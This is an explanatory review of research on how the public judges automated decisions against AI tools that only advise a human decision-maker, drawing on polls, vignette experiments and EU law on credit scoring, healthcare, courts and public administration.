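# How lay people judge automated decisions and advisory AI tools

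## What separates a system that decides from a tool that advises?

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use computer systems to make predictions about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. In some organisations the system's output takes effect automatically, while in others a member of staff reads it and then decides. Researchers in psychology, economics and related fields have asked lay people what they think of these two arrangements, and how much their opinion depends on the system's accuracy and the consequences of its errors. The arrangements are harder to tell apart than they sound, and some of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because the researchers compared different things.

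When a woman asks her bank for a €10,000 loan, the bank can handle her application in four ways. A loan officer can read her payslips and bank statements and decide alone. The officer can also look at a credit score, an estimate of how likely she is to repay, and choose how much weight to give it. Software can recommend a refusal, which the officer then approves or changes. Or the software can refuse her and send the letter without anyone at the bank opening her file.

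The letter that nobody checked is an automated decision because a system, not a person, decided the case and put the decision into effect. The score and the recommendation come from an advisory tool, a system that gives information, a score or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. An officer who can review and change the software's output before it takes effect is a human in the loop. The degree of automation is how much of the decision the bank leaves to the system, from supplying information to deciding alone.

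A score and a recommendation are both advice, but a recommendation leaves the officer less to judge. An officer given only a score must decide what number is good enough. A recommendation already includes that judgement, because somebody at the bank chose a cut-off when setting up the software. People therefore shape even automated decisions by writing the rule, though they do not look at the applicant.

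A bank can also mix the arrangements, for instance by letting the software approve easy cases and sending doubtful ones to an officer. It can offer an appeal too, in which an officer reconsiders a refusal after the letter has gone out. The appeal may help the applicant a great deal, but the officer is not in the loop in the sense used here, because the automated decision has already taken effect.

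The line blurs when the officer nearly always follows the software. Suppose an officer receives 1,000 recommendations in a year and changes five of them. On paper a person decided every case, but 995 applicants got the result the software would have produced alone. An officer who reads each file with care and agrees because the recommendations are good could end the year with five changes, and so could one who clicks "approve" with little thought. The count therefore does not prove that an officer approves recommendations without judging them. The two officers' results would differ only in cases where the recommendation was wrong, and nobody can identify those cases in advance.

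The officer's role is more than a formality when the officer can disagree in practice, with time to read the file, some information that the software lacks, and no penalty for departing from the recommendation. Even these conditions may not be enough. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experiments on how people interact with machines, describes many in which people followed wrong advice or failed to notice what the system had missed, a tendency called automation bias.

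### The same line in law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits, with exceptions, decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a credit score was such a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its clients decided. The court held that the score itself counts as the decision where it plays a "determining role" in granting credit. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

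Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers must build high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, so that people can oversee them and override their output.

These rules are changing. The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 from a prohibition to a conditional permission, according to the campaign group EDRi (2026), though EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) suggests that member states dropped the idea early on. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), member states agreed their position in October 2026 and Parliament should follow in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that, and Article 22 remains unchanged until that text becomes law. Postponed deadlines under the AI Act have applied since July 2026 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22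 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most decisions without meaningful human involvement if organisations provide safeguards.

### Who is judging

The loan officer, the applicant and a stranger who reads about the case in a newspaper have different things to lose, so they may not agree. The officer is the user, who works with the system's output or chooses whether to hand the decision over to it. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The newspaper reader is an observer, who judges the arrangement but is neither user nor subject.

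*The future of artificial intelligence at work* (Langer and Landers, 2021) reviews research on decisions in working life, and is organised around the difference between decisions that a system automates and those that it "augments", where a person keeps some control. Early research had concentrated on decision-makers. The review covers the people whom a decision targets, whom it calls second parties, and those who watch its effects, whom it calls third parties. It looks at their attitudes, such as trust, their perceptions of fairness, and their behaviour. Reactions to automation include an applicant's attempts to work out what the software rewards and provide it, as well as complaints.

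They conclude that reactions differ according to whether some human control remains, and that researchers have paid too little attention to the design of the system itself, for instance how much of its workings people can see. Both conclusions are reasons to be careful with general claims that people like or dislike "algorithms".

The experiments that Chugunova and Sele collected include examples from each standpoint. Some participants were users, who chose between their own forecast and a computer's. Warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba were decision subjects. In a field experiment, some received their lists of goods to collect from an algorithm and others from a human manager, and they thought the algorithm's lists fairer. In other experiments, observers thought less of doctors who used automated decision support, but not of doctors who consulted a colleague. The workers were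 comparing two ways of assigning tasks, while the observers were comparing two sources of help for a doctor, so it would be a mistake to read the first result as approval of automation and the second as disapproval.

Survey answers can be hard to interpret because surveys often ask people to imagine being in a position they are not in. A respondent who pictures herself applying for a loan answers as a decision subject, but the software's decision has no effect on her finances. She may also never have encountered an arrangement like the one in the question.

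### Two ways of being wrong

Lenders make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a case wrongly flagged, such as a reliable borrower whom the software classes as a future defaulter. A false negative is a case wrongly missed, here a future defaulter whom the software classes as reliable. ("Positive" is a confusing word for a refusal. It means only that the software found what it was looking for.)

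A single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 loan applicants would default if the bank lent to them. The bank's software flags 150 applicants, 70 of whom would default. That makes 80 false positives and 30 false negatives, so the software classifies 890 applicants correctly, or 89%. If the bank instead lent to everyone, it would be right about the 900 reliable borrowers and wrong about the 100 defaulters, and its accuracy would rise to 90%. No reliable borrower would be refused, but the bank would have stopped screening applicants.

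A respondent who learns only that a system is "90% accurate" cannot tell which of these situations she is judging. The errors also harm different people. A false positive denies a loan to a reliable borrower, while a false negative mostly harms the bank, although it also leaves a borrower with a debt she cannot repay. The bank discovers its false negatives when repayments stop, but it seldom discovers its false positives, because applicants who were refused a loan have no chance to show that they would have repaid it.

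How much this matters depends on the stakes, meaning how much a decision, or an error in it, can harm or benefit the people affected. Wrongly refusing a family a mortgage can keep them from buying a house, which is far more serious than wrongly refusing them credit for a new phone.

### Aversion, appreciation and the comparison behind them

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's when the algorithm's is at least as good. Algorithm appreciation means preferring an algorithm's judgement to a human's when the human's is at least as good. Applying either definition requires some knowledge of how well each performs. For example, an applicant who prefers a careful officer to bad software is not showing algorithm aversion, because the officer is the better judge. Researchers often use both terms more loosely, for any preference for humans or algorithms.

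Dietvorst and coauthors, whose experiments gave algorithm aversion its name, asked participants to predict how well business-school graduates would do and how many passengers airlines would carry. Chugunova and Sele recount that participants could make the forecasts themselves or leave the task to an algorithm. Participants knew that the algorithm had made mistakes, and they tended to choose their own forecasts even though it consistently beat them. Logg and colleagues, who coined the term algorithm appreciation, found what looks like the opposite. Their participants estimated a person's weight from sight, or predicted how popular a song would become, and could take advice from other people or from an algorithm. They chose the algorithm's advice more often and gave it more weight.

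Chugunova and Sele propose that the two results differ because of who held authority over the decision. Dietvorst's participants had to give up the decision, whereas Logg's kept it and only took advice. On this view, people resist handing a decision to a machine but are happy to let it inform them. The explanation is attractive and matches the distinction between an automated decision and an advisory tool, but Chugunova and Sele offer it as a hypothesis and acknowledge that it rests on relatively few studies.

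The caution is justified because the two sets of experiments differ in other ways. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm err, while Logg's had no information about its record. Dietvorst's participants also weighed the algorithm against their own judgement, which makes overconfidence a factor, while Logg's weighed it against other people's. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task, they found that participants could show aversion when the alternative was their own judgement and appreciation when it was somebody else's. The amount of authority that participants gave up therefore cannot fully explain the different results.

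To compare what people think of automated decisions and advisory tools, a researcher has to keep the software the same and change only what the loan officer does with its output. If a study asks whether the officer or the software should decide, and people choose the officer, the researcher can't tell whether they dislike software in any role or object only to its having the final word. Asking whether the officer should take advice from a colleague or from a score doesn't test the difference either, because a person decides in both cases. Far fewer studies vary only the software's role than a casual reader of the literature would suppose.

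### How researchers measure these attitudes

In an opinion poll, researchers ask a sample of the public the same questions, such as whether it is acceptable for a bank to let software decide on loans. In a vignette experiment, people rate short descriptions of cases whose details the researcher varies at random, so one respondent may read about software that refuses the applicant and another about software that advises an officer. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles that differ at random on several attributes, such as two lending systems with different error rates and amounts of human review. Their choices show how much weight they give each attribute. In an incentivised choice experiment, participants' choices affect their own payment.

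Vignettes are cheap and give researchers close control over the details, but Langer and Landers worry that the field relies on them so heavily that its findings may not carry over to other settings. An advantage of incentivised choices is that participants lose money if they distrust a good algorithm. However, these suit studies of people who use a tool better than studies of people subject to a decision, because researchers can more easily pay a user for an accurate forecast than refuse someone a real mortgage for an experiment.

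## What do people say in opinion polls?

Many polls about AI ask whether people are comfortable with it without saying whether it would decide or only advise. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports an exception. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 US adults about eight healthcare tasks. For each task, respondents could accept AI working on its own, accept it if a human did a final review, or reject it entirely.

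Answers depended heavily on the task. For translation for a patient, 26% accepted AI on its own, 52% wanted human review and 12% wanted no AI. For insurance claim decisions, only 5% accepted AI on its own and 46% wanted no AI. Solid majorities were open to AI scheduling, most often with a human checking it. About half or more would let AI analyse or explain scans and laboratory results under human review, but few favoured AI making a diagnosis alone.

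Yam and colleagues conclude that openness to AI depends on what is at stake. This is probably part of the explanation, but translation and insurance claims differ in other ways too. Unlike a translator, an insurer makes decisions about the patient, and it saves money when it refuses a claim. According to the local news report *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), at least half of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies handle AI in healthcare, while only 25% had as little confidence in doctors. Some of the 46% may therefore distrust the insurer more than the software. To find out, Pew would have to ask what people think of claims decided by the insurer's staff.

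People also want to know when AI is involved. Yam and colleagues note that in earlier Pew research, Americans wanted this more for direct medical decisions than for back-office administration.

### When the patient is the respondent

When Pew asked people how they would feel if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, 60% said they would be uncomfortable, 30% said they would be comfortable and 10% were not sure. These answers look less favourable than those about scans and laboratory results, although a doctor is present in both cases.

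One possible reason is that respondents had to imagine being the subject of the decision rather than an observer. Another is that the question doesn't specify what the doctor would do with the AI's output. A doctor who "uses" AI might read its suggestion after reaching her own diagnosis, or she might pass its diagnosis on to the patient unchanged. Respondents had to guess which use the question referred to, and the poll offered no separate answer for those who would accept only the first.

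The polling company Gallup did specify the doctor's role. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of US adults would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them. Patients were also more open to this than healthcare providers assumed. The contrast with Pew's reluctant majority suggests that the power to override matters, but it can't establish this because Gallup and Pew put different questions to different samples.

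Other questions leave even less room for a mixed arrangement. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 62.9% said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. These people would not trust AI to make the change itself, but some of them might not object to a doctor who consulted AI before writing the prescription.

### Age, income and education

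Pew's answers about people's own doctors varied between groups. The table gives figures from the report's *Appendix* (Pasquini, 2026).

| Group | Comfortable | Uncomfortable | Not sure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All US adults | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Men | 36% | 54% | 10% |
| Women | 24% | 65% | 10% |
| Aged 18–29 | 23% | 68% | 9% |
| Aged 30–49 | 29% | 60% | 11% |
| Aged 50–64 | 34% | 55% | 10% |
| Aged 65 and over | 34% | 57% | 9% |
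| College graduates | 34% | 59% | 7% |
| Postgraduates | 41% | 53% | 6% |

The youngest adults were the least comfortable. Even among postgraduates, more people were uncomfortable than comfortable. Income made a larger difference than age. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, 43% of higher-income adults were comfortable, compared with 22% of lower-income adults.

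Openness to AI varied with income and education for all eight tasks. For example, 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI handling prescription refills, with or without human review, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. Pew also found that 65% of Asian adults would let AI play a part in decisions on insurance claims, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of White and 39% of Black adults. The Asian sample represents English speakers only. Only 5% of all adults would let AI decide claims alone, so most of those open to its use wanted a human to check the result.

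These differences do not show why wealthier people are more willing. They may expect better care from their doctors whatever tools the doctors use, or find it easier to get a second opinion if something goes wrong.

### Has opinion changed?

Pew asked 11,004 adults a similar question about their own healthcare in December 2022. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with the use of AI, the same share as in 2026 (Becker's Hospital Review, *60% of Americans uncomfortable with AI in medical care*). The share who were comfortable has fallen by nine percentage points, from 39% in 2022, according to IT-Online. However, "comfortable" and "uncomfortable" made up 99% of answers in 2022, whereas a tenth of respondents in 2026 said they were not sure. Comfort may have fallen because some people chose a "not sure" option that was not available before, so the figures are weak evidence that the public has turned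 against AI in medicine.

Overall, expectations about how AI will affect patients' health hardly changed between 2022 and 2026. In 2022, 38% of respondents thought AI would lead to better outcomes and 33% thought it would lead to worse ones. In 2026, the figures were 37% and 36%.

Although the average was stable, opinion moved in opposite directions in different groups. Among adults under 30, the share expecting worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45%. The share expecting harm also rose among Black and Hispanic adults, by 11 or 12 points. Among those aged 65 and over, the share expecting better outcomes rose by eight points to 42%.

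People preferred advice to automation before these changes. In a report carried by KION about the 2022 survey, Tyson, a researcher at Pew, said the centre's earlier surveys had found "a good amount of support" for AI that helps a human make a judgement, and less for AI as the final decision-maker.

### The European survey behind the 64%

In autumn 2018, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned a broader survey of 10,960 people across all 28 countries then in the EU. *What Europe Knows and Thinks About Algorithms* (Grzymek and Puntschuh, 2019) reports that 64% felt uneasy about computers making decisions about them and preferred humans to make them.

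Respondents chose between two statements. The first was that they would rather be judged by algorithms because algorithms are more objective and treat everyone alike. The second was that they felt uneasy and preferred human decisions, even though algorithms might be objective. Only 16% chose the first. Neither statement covered a person deciding with a computer's help, so a loan applicant who wanted an officer to consult a credit score would probably have chosen the second, as would an applicant who wanted no software at all.

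A separate question did distinguish between deciding and advising. For each of ten uses, respondents could choose a computer that decides alone, a computer that makes suggestions to a human who decides, or a human who decides without suggestions. Grzymek and Puntschuh found that respondents were content to leave tasks such as spell-checking to the computer, but that a clear majority wanted it to make suggestions at most in decisions about work, loans and medicine.

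Relatively few people wanted to exclude the computer altogether. Only 19% wanted a human to assess creditworthiness without its suggestions, and 27% wanted this for the first selection of job applicants. In the same sample, 64% had said they preferred humans to decide about them, so at least 45% of all respondents preferred human decisions in general but did not ask for a human to assess credit unaided. Many of them presumably did not object to a computer's advice, though some may have chosen none of the three arrangements.

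Diagnosis was the exception, because more people wanted a human to decide alone (38%) than accepted a computer in either role (31%). The remaining 31% chose none of the three arrangements, which suggests that many people had no settled opinion.

Many respondents also knew little about algorithms. Almost half (48%) did not know what an algorithm was. Only 36% knew that algorithms helped to assess creditworthiness, and 22% that they helped to diagnose disease. But there was little evidence that people preferred humans because they were unfamiliar with algorithms. Among the 8% who said they knew a lot about algorithms, 71% thought that algorithmic decisions brought more benefits than problems, compared with 46% of all respondents. Yet 60% of this group preferred humans to make decisions about them, only slightly fewer than in the whole sample.

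Poles are another example of people who like algorithms but do not want them to decide alone. Poland was the only one of the six largest countries where a majority (56%) saw more benefits than problems, but it also had the highest support for banning decisions made by computers alone, at 38%. In Britain, where people were least uneasy about computers making decisions about them, 21% supported a ban. French respondents were more sceptical of the technology itself, and 46% wanted doctors to diagnose disease without a computer's suggestions.

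Across the EU, 28% supported such a ban, while half wanted a right to a second opinion from a human who could correct the computer's decision. Some Europeans who were uneasy about automated decisions therefore seem willing to allow them if they can appeal. An appeal is a different safeguard from the final review that Pew offered its respondents.

The survey is eight years old and predates the wide use of chatbots based on large language models, so its percentages are a poor guide to European opinion today. The gap between the answers to its two questions is still useful because it shows how easily a preference for human decisions can be mistaken for a rejection of computer advice.

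### What the questions leave out

Some polls ask about human control too broadly to show who people think should decide an individual case. In September 2026 AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 US adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed. But one respondent may have been thinking of a computer that refuses loans and another of a system that nobody can switch off. Someone could also want the government to regulate AI strictly and still be happy for a bank to approve small loans automatically.

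Even in their more specific questions, Pew and the Bertelsmann Stiftung did not tell respondents how often the software was wrong, or how often a doctor or loan officer doing the same work was wrong. Respondents had to make their own estimates, which probably differed. In Pew's survey, 55% of upper-income adults expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of lower-income adults. Upper-income adults were also more comfortable with AI in their own care. People may accept AI when they expect it to work well, or people with good healthcare may be more optimistic about everything their doctors do.

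Without this information, it is hard to know why people prefer human review. One patient may want a doctor to check the AI because she believes it makes more mistakes than doctors do. Another may want the check even if the AI makes fewer mistakes, perhaps because he wants somebody to explain the diagnosis. Pew's survey would count both as supporters of human review, though evidence that the AI was more accurate might change only the first patient's answer.

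The Bertelsmann Stiftung came closest to separating these motives when it conceded in its poll that algorithms might be objective. Most people still chose the human. But people can accept that a computer is objective without thinking it is accurate, since it can apply the same rule to everyone and still be wrong about many of them.

Respondents also did not have to consider how long a human check would take or how good it would be. A patient who speaks little English may have to choose between an AI translation now and an interpreter next week. The 52% who wanted a human to review AI translations may have pictured someone fluent in both languages, but a hospital could give the job to a nurse who speaks only one and cannot tell whether the translation is right.

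## What changes when only the human's part in the decision is varied?

The polls left people to guess how a doctor or a loan officer would use the software. In a vignette experiment, researchers can describe the human's role and randomly assign people to read different versions. If the groups are large enough, random assignment gives them a similar mix of people, so a clear difference between their average ratings comes from the human's role.

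Most researchers have compared a human with a machine rather than varying only the human's part, and their results conflict. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review by Starke and three coauthors, covers fourteen studies of whether people find human or algorithmic decisions fairer. In one, 54% of respondents expected a computer to decide more fairly, and 33% expected a human to. In several others, including some on criminal justice, people considered human decisions fairer. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict, since people tended to think algorithms were fairer at simple tasks and humans were fairer at tasks that call for intuition.

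### Information, recommendation or automated decision

Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, compared advisory tools with automated decisions using vignettes added to the German Internet Panel in July 2021. The panel's organisers had drawn people aged 16 to 75 at random and supplied basic computers to some who were offline, so the sample represents the German population better than the paid volunteers in most such experiments. In all, 3,930 people gave usable fairness ratings.

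In some of the vignettes, an employment agency must decide which job seekers to offer a support measure. In every version, the agency has a computer program with data on each person's past periods of work and unemployment. In the mainly human version, an employee compares the job seeker with others who have successfully completed a measure, and then decides. In the recommendation version, the program makes the comparison and recommends a decision, but the employee makes the final decision. In the automated version, the program makes both the comparison and the decision.

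The remaining vignettes were about banks, employers and prisons. Kern and colleagues varied whether the decision would help or hurt the person. An employer, for example, might be hiring someone or dismissing someone during probation. The prison vignettes covered only early release, because they thought a punitive version too problematic to show people. They also varied whether the program used information about the person from the internet. With the three human roles, this made 12 vignettes each for the bank, the employer and the employment agency, and six for the prison, or 42 altogether. Each respondent read one vignette from each setting and rated its fairness and its acceptability on four-point scales.

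On average, respondents rated a recommendation followed by a human decision about as fair as a mainly human decision, and automated decisions as less fair than either. Automation lost the most support in the employer and prison vignettes, which already had the lowest ratings. In the bank vignette, respondents rated the recommendation somewhat fairer than the mainly human decision. Kern and colleagues suggest that lending may seem easier to standardise than hiring or parole, though they did not ask respondents about this.

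Across all the vignettes, respondents chose "not at all fair" and "a little fair" more often than "somewhat fair" and "very fair". They objected less when a human made the decision, but many still had doubts about a computer's involvement.

Respondents rated the recommendation and the mainly human decision equally, but both versions describe an advisory tool. Even in the mainly human version, the program supplies the employee with data. Respondents therefore did not seem to mind, on average, when the tool went from supplying information to recommending a decision. The ratings don't show whether they would have preferred an employee with no program, because no respondent read about one.

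The raters weren't told how often the program or the staff made mistakes either, so their ratings, like the poll answers, don't distinguish doubts about accuracy from a wish for a human to decide.

Kern and colleagues asked about acceptability as well as fairness because a person might consider a system unfair but accept it for its efficiency. Few respondents seem to have made that distinction. The rank correlation between the two ratings was 0.907, where 1 would mean that both put the vignettes in identical order. Both questions may have measured general approval of the program's use, or some respondents may have saved effort by giving the same answer twice. Either way, "fair" in these results probably means something close to "I approve" rather than a considered view about, say, the equal treatment of applicants.

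Ratings also varied widely between people. After Kern and colleagues accounted for the content of the vignettes, about half of the remaining variation was between respondents, with some rating nearly everything high and others rating nearly everything low. People also differed in how much they minded automation. Those who worried about their privacy gave lower ratings in the bank, employer and employment agency vignettes, and in the prison vignettes they were especially critical of automated decisions. Age and gender made little difference to how people judged the human's role. People who owned many digital devices were no keener on automation, and in some settings they marked automated decisions down more than others did.

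Two other details of the vignettes affected the ratings. Respondents disliked the use of internet data, even though it might improve the predictions. They also thought it fairer to use a program to hire people or offer them support than to dismiss them or cut their benefits, but they made no such distinction in the bank vignettes.

### When the human usually follows the machine

The employee in the recommendation vignette might study every file or might approve whatever the program suggests. Respondents had to decide for themselves which kind of employee to picture. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, told their participants. They recruited 1,598 Americans through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned about 400 of them to each of four arrangements:

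- **Human alone.** An official analyses the case material and decides.
- **High involvement.** An algorithm analyses the material, but the official always carries out a separate analysis before deciding.
- **Low involvement.** The official can decide differently from the algorithm but usually relies on its analysis, and only sometimes carries out another.
- **Machine alone.** The algorithm decides, and no official can override it.

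Each participant read about the same arrangement in three settings. Police officers had to predict where in a city violent crime would occur, a school board had to predict which applicants would graduate, and immigration officers had to predict where refugees would find work. Participants rated the fairness of each procedure from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), and then the accuracy of its predictions on a similar scale. The table shows the average ratings.

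| | Human alone | High involvement | Low involvement | Machine alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fairness: policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| Fairness: school admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Fairness: refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| Fairness: all settings | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |
| Expected accuracy: all settings | 4.90 | 5.20 | 5.01 | 4.83 |

Participants rated decisions with high human involvement as the fairest and those made by the machine alone as the least fair. The difference was just over half a point, and even the machine's decisions scored above the midpoint of the scale. Automated decisions appear to have been received better than in Germany, although the two studies used different scales and very different samples. Men made up 63% of the American participants, more than half were under 35, and most had a degree. The differences between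 the four randomly assigned groups are more informative than how high the scores were.

Low involvement scored almost the same as a human alone, 4.84 against 4.89. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach take this as a sign that people are fairly open to delegation, since an official who usually follows the algorithm seemed no less fair than one who did all the work. But the experiment could have missed a small difference. By their calculation, an experiment of this size can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.27 to 0.45 points, depending on how strict the test is. The average also combines different results across settings. In school admissions, low involvement scored 0.29 points below a human alone, a statistically significant difference. In policing, it scored 0.23 points above, though that difference could be due to chance.

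The police account for much of this pattern. Participants rated an officer acting alone no higher than a machine acting alone, but rated a school board well above a machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced people's trust in officers. They also note that the school board was a group, while one person made each of the other decisions. People who ask for a human decision presumably have a particular kind of human in mind, much as Pew's respondents may have been thinking of their insurer when they rejected AI for insurance claims.

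High involvement also requires more work than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. As Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge, the algorithm does not replace any human work. It adds a second analysis to the official's own. Participants may have liked this arrangement because two analyses seemed safer than one. If so, they might have been just as pleased with two officials and no algorithm. The experiment did not include that option, so it does not show whether the algorithm itself added anything.

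Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants whether they would want the procedure if it affected them personally, and whether they would want it for the public. The answers did not seem to differ. This is mild evidence that observers and decision subjects want similar procedures, but the participants only imagined being subjects.

### How much of the gap is about accuracy

Participants expected high involvement to produce the best predictions. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted the fairness scores for expected accuracy, the advantage of high involvement over a human alone shrank and was only marginally significant. People seem to have preferred the combination largely because they thought it would be right more often.

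The same adjustment barely changed the result for the machine. Participants did not expect it to be significantly less accurate than a human, yet they still considered it less fair. Their objection to a machine deciding alone was therefore not mainly that they thought machines make more mistakes. After the adjustment, low human involvement scored slightly below a human deciding alone. This might mean that people object to the official doing so little, even when they expect the arrangement to produce good predictions, but the evidence for this is weak.

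Expected accuracy also accounted for some differences between demographic groups. Women gave lower fairness ratings than men, but much of this gap disappeared after controlling for their lower expectations of accuracy. Black participants expected much higher accuracy than others (5.65 versus 4.75) and also gave higher fairness ratings. Women were also less comfortable with AI than men in Pew's poll, and it would be useful to know whether they expected it to make more mistakes.

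However, these were participants' own guesses about accuracy, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not assign at random. Participants rated fairness first, so those who called a procedure fair may have been inclined to call it accurate too. Their belief about accuracy would then be a result of the fairness rating, not its cause. The guesses probably also underestimated the machine's accuracy, because statistical models usually predict better than people do. Conjoint experiments avoid the first problem by telling participants how accurate each system is.

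### Which part of the work the computer does

A court could automate one step in reaching a verdict, such as finding the relevant law, and leave the others to the judge. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, asked 269 Lithuanians about four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing between possible decisions, and carrying out the decision, for example by writing up the verdict. For each step, respondents picked which of five levels of automation, from none to full, they thought most likely to ensure a fair verdict.

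Forty percent of respondents chose the intermediate level of automation for gathering information, at which the computer finds and filters the material and highlights what is relevant. Only 17% to 21% chose that level for each of the later steps, which were analysing the material, making the decision and carrying it out. A low level was the most common choice for those steps. On average, respondents wanted about half a level less automation for each later step than for gathering information. Their preferences did not differ significantly among the three later steps.

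Even a low level of automation gave the computer substantial tasks. At the analysis step, the computer would analyse the data and make predictions, which the judge would then interpret. At the choice step, both would rank the options, with the judge's ranking taking priority. At the last step, the computer would carry out the decision once a human had approved it. People who chose these options wanted a judge with an advisory tool, so they should not be counted as opponents of computers in court.

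The levels also differed in more than the amount of automation. At full automation of the first step, the computer would gather and filter the material without showing any of it to the judge, so a respondent could object to the secrecy rather than the automation. Each step defined its levels separately, so "low" at one step is not exactly equivalent to "low" at another, and the half-level difference is only a rough measure.

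Barysė and Sarel asked every respondent about all four steps rather than assigning people to different versions. They recruited through a legal news site, Facebook groups, universities and word of mouth. A fifth of the respondents worked in law, and more than half had been to court in some role. The lawyers wanted even less automation of the final step than other people did. Barysė and Sarel suggest that the lawyers may be drawing on experience or protecting their income.

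The Germans in the experiment by Kern and colleagues cared less than the Lithuanians about who did the analysis. They rated the employment agency's recommendation version about as highly as the version in which staff made the comparison themselves, whereas the Lithuanians wanted the computer to do less as soon as the task went from finding material to interpreting it. The court setting may explain the difference, since the Germans were also warier of computers in decisions about prisoners. The question format could also explain it, because people who have to choose a level for each of four steps will naturally look for differences between the steps. The Germans saw only one version for each setting, so they could not compare versions.

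### Flagging a case and deciding it

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology focused on the people affected by the decisions. They first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to tourists about a system that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use to help find illegal holiday rentals. Most were optimistic about using AI, and many thought it good at the initial screening. Eight said that civil servants could correct its errors. Some also wanted a person they could argue with, or who would understand their circumstances.

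Yurrita and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 223 online participants considered a case from the point of view of the person affected by the decision. In the automated version, an AI system assessed a reported property and the city sent the owner a warning letter based on its output. In the other version, the system flagged the property, and a civil servant assessed the output and decided whether to send the letter. The researchers also varied whether the system applied fixed rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used the public registry or camera footage.

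The researchers use "decision-makers' configuration" to mean the combination of human and software. They did not vary who the civil servant was, and participants learned nothing about the official's seniority or background. The experiment therefore can't show whether a panel would have seemed fairer than one person, or whether owners would have trusted some officials more than others.

Participants gave the civil servant and the AI system together higher ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity than they gave the AI system alone. They also rated the combination about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale, more than twice the largest average gap that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found. People who rated the decision-maker's ability and integrity highly tended to rate the process as fair, while benevolence made no significant difference once these were taken into account. Both benevolence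 ratings were low, at −0.49 for the civil servant and the AI system together and −1.68 for the AI system alone on a scale from −3 to 3. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect on integrity ratings by itself.

The order of the questions may partly explain the large gap. Participants rated the decision-maker's qualities, and explained their ratings in writing, before they rated fairness. By then they had spent several minutes thinking about who was making the decision.

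Yurrita and colleagues offer another explanation, that people may see more value in an official who makes decisions with advice than in one who supervises a machine. In two earlier experiments, one of them their own, the human checked the algorithm's decisions or stepped in when it was unsure, and people did not rate this process as significantly fairer than a fully automated one. In the rental experiment, the AI system only flagged cases and the civil servant made each decision. The gap between high and low involvement in the American experiment also supports this explanation. But the earlier experiments differed from the rental experiment in other ways too, so researchers would need to compare a supervisor with a decision-maker in the same story to be sure which difference mattered.

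### Does taking advice cost an official trust?

The American experiment suggests that using an advisory tool does not necessarily lower residents' trust in officials. The German experiment cannot test this because it did not include officials without a tool. In policing and refugee placement, officials who received the algorithm's assessment and still did their own analysis scored higher than officials working alone. In school admissions they scored about the same, but officials who usually relied on the assessment and seldom did their own analysis scored somewhat lower.

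Earlier experiments also give little sign that people consider a human's decision less fair when an algorithm assists. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite one by Simmons, in which 600 participants considered a judge's bail decisions equally fair whether or not a computer program had assisted. In experiments with public employees, Nagtegaal found that a human with an algorithm seemed fairer than a human alone for complex tasks. Yurrita and colleagues point out that this advantage appeared when the same people compared both arrangements, but not when separate groups each rated one. Participants who see both may notice that one adds a source of information to the other.

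A Hungarian experiment could be read as evidence that AI advice lowers trust. RECENS's *New publication by Ferenc Orbán and Ádám Stefkovics* (2025) describes a survey of 2,100 people about hypothetical decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. Some read about decisions with human involvement and others about decisions supported by AI. Respondents trusted the decisions with human involvement more in every area except investment. The difference was smaller among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality.

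But Orbán and Stefkovics describe the second group's decisions both as supported by automated decision-making and as made by it. If respondents pictured a doctor reading a computer's suggestion, the computer's advice reduced their trust. If they pictured a computer making the diagnosis, the experiment is another comparison between a human and a machine, and the result is unsurprising. In either case, the exception for investment suggests that people do not automatically prefer the human when the task is mostly about numbers and money.

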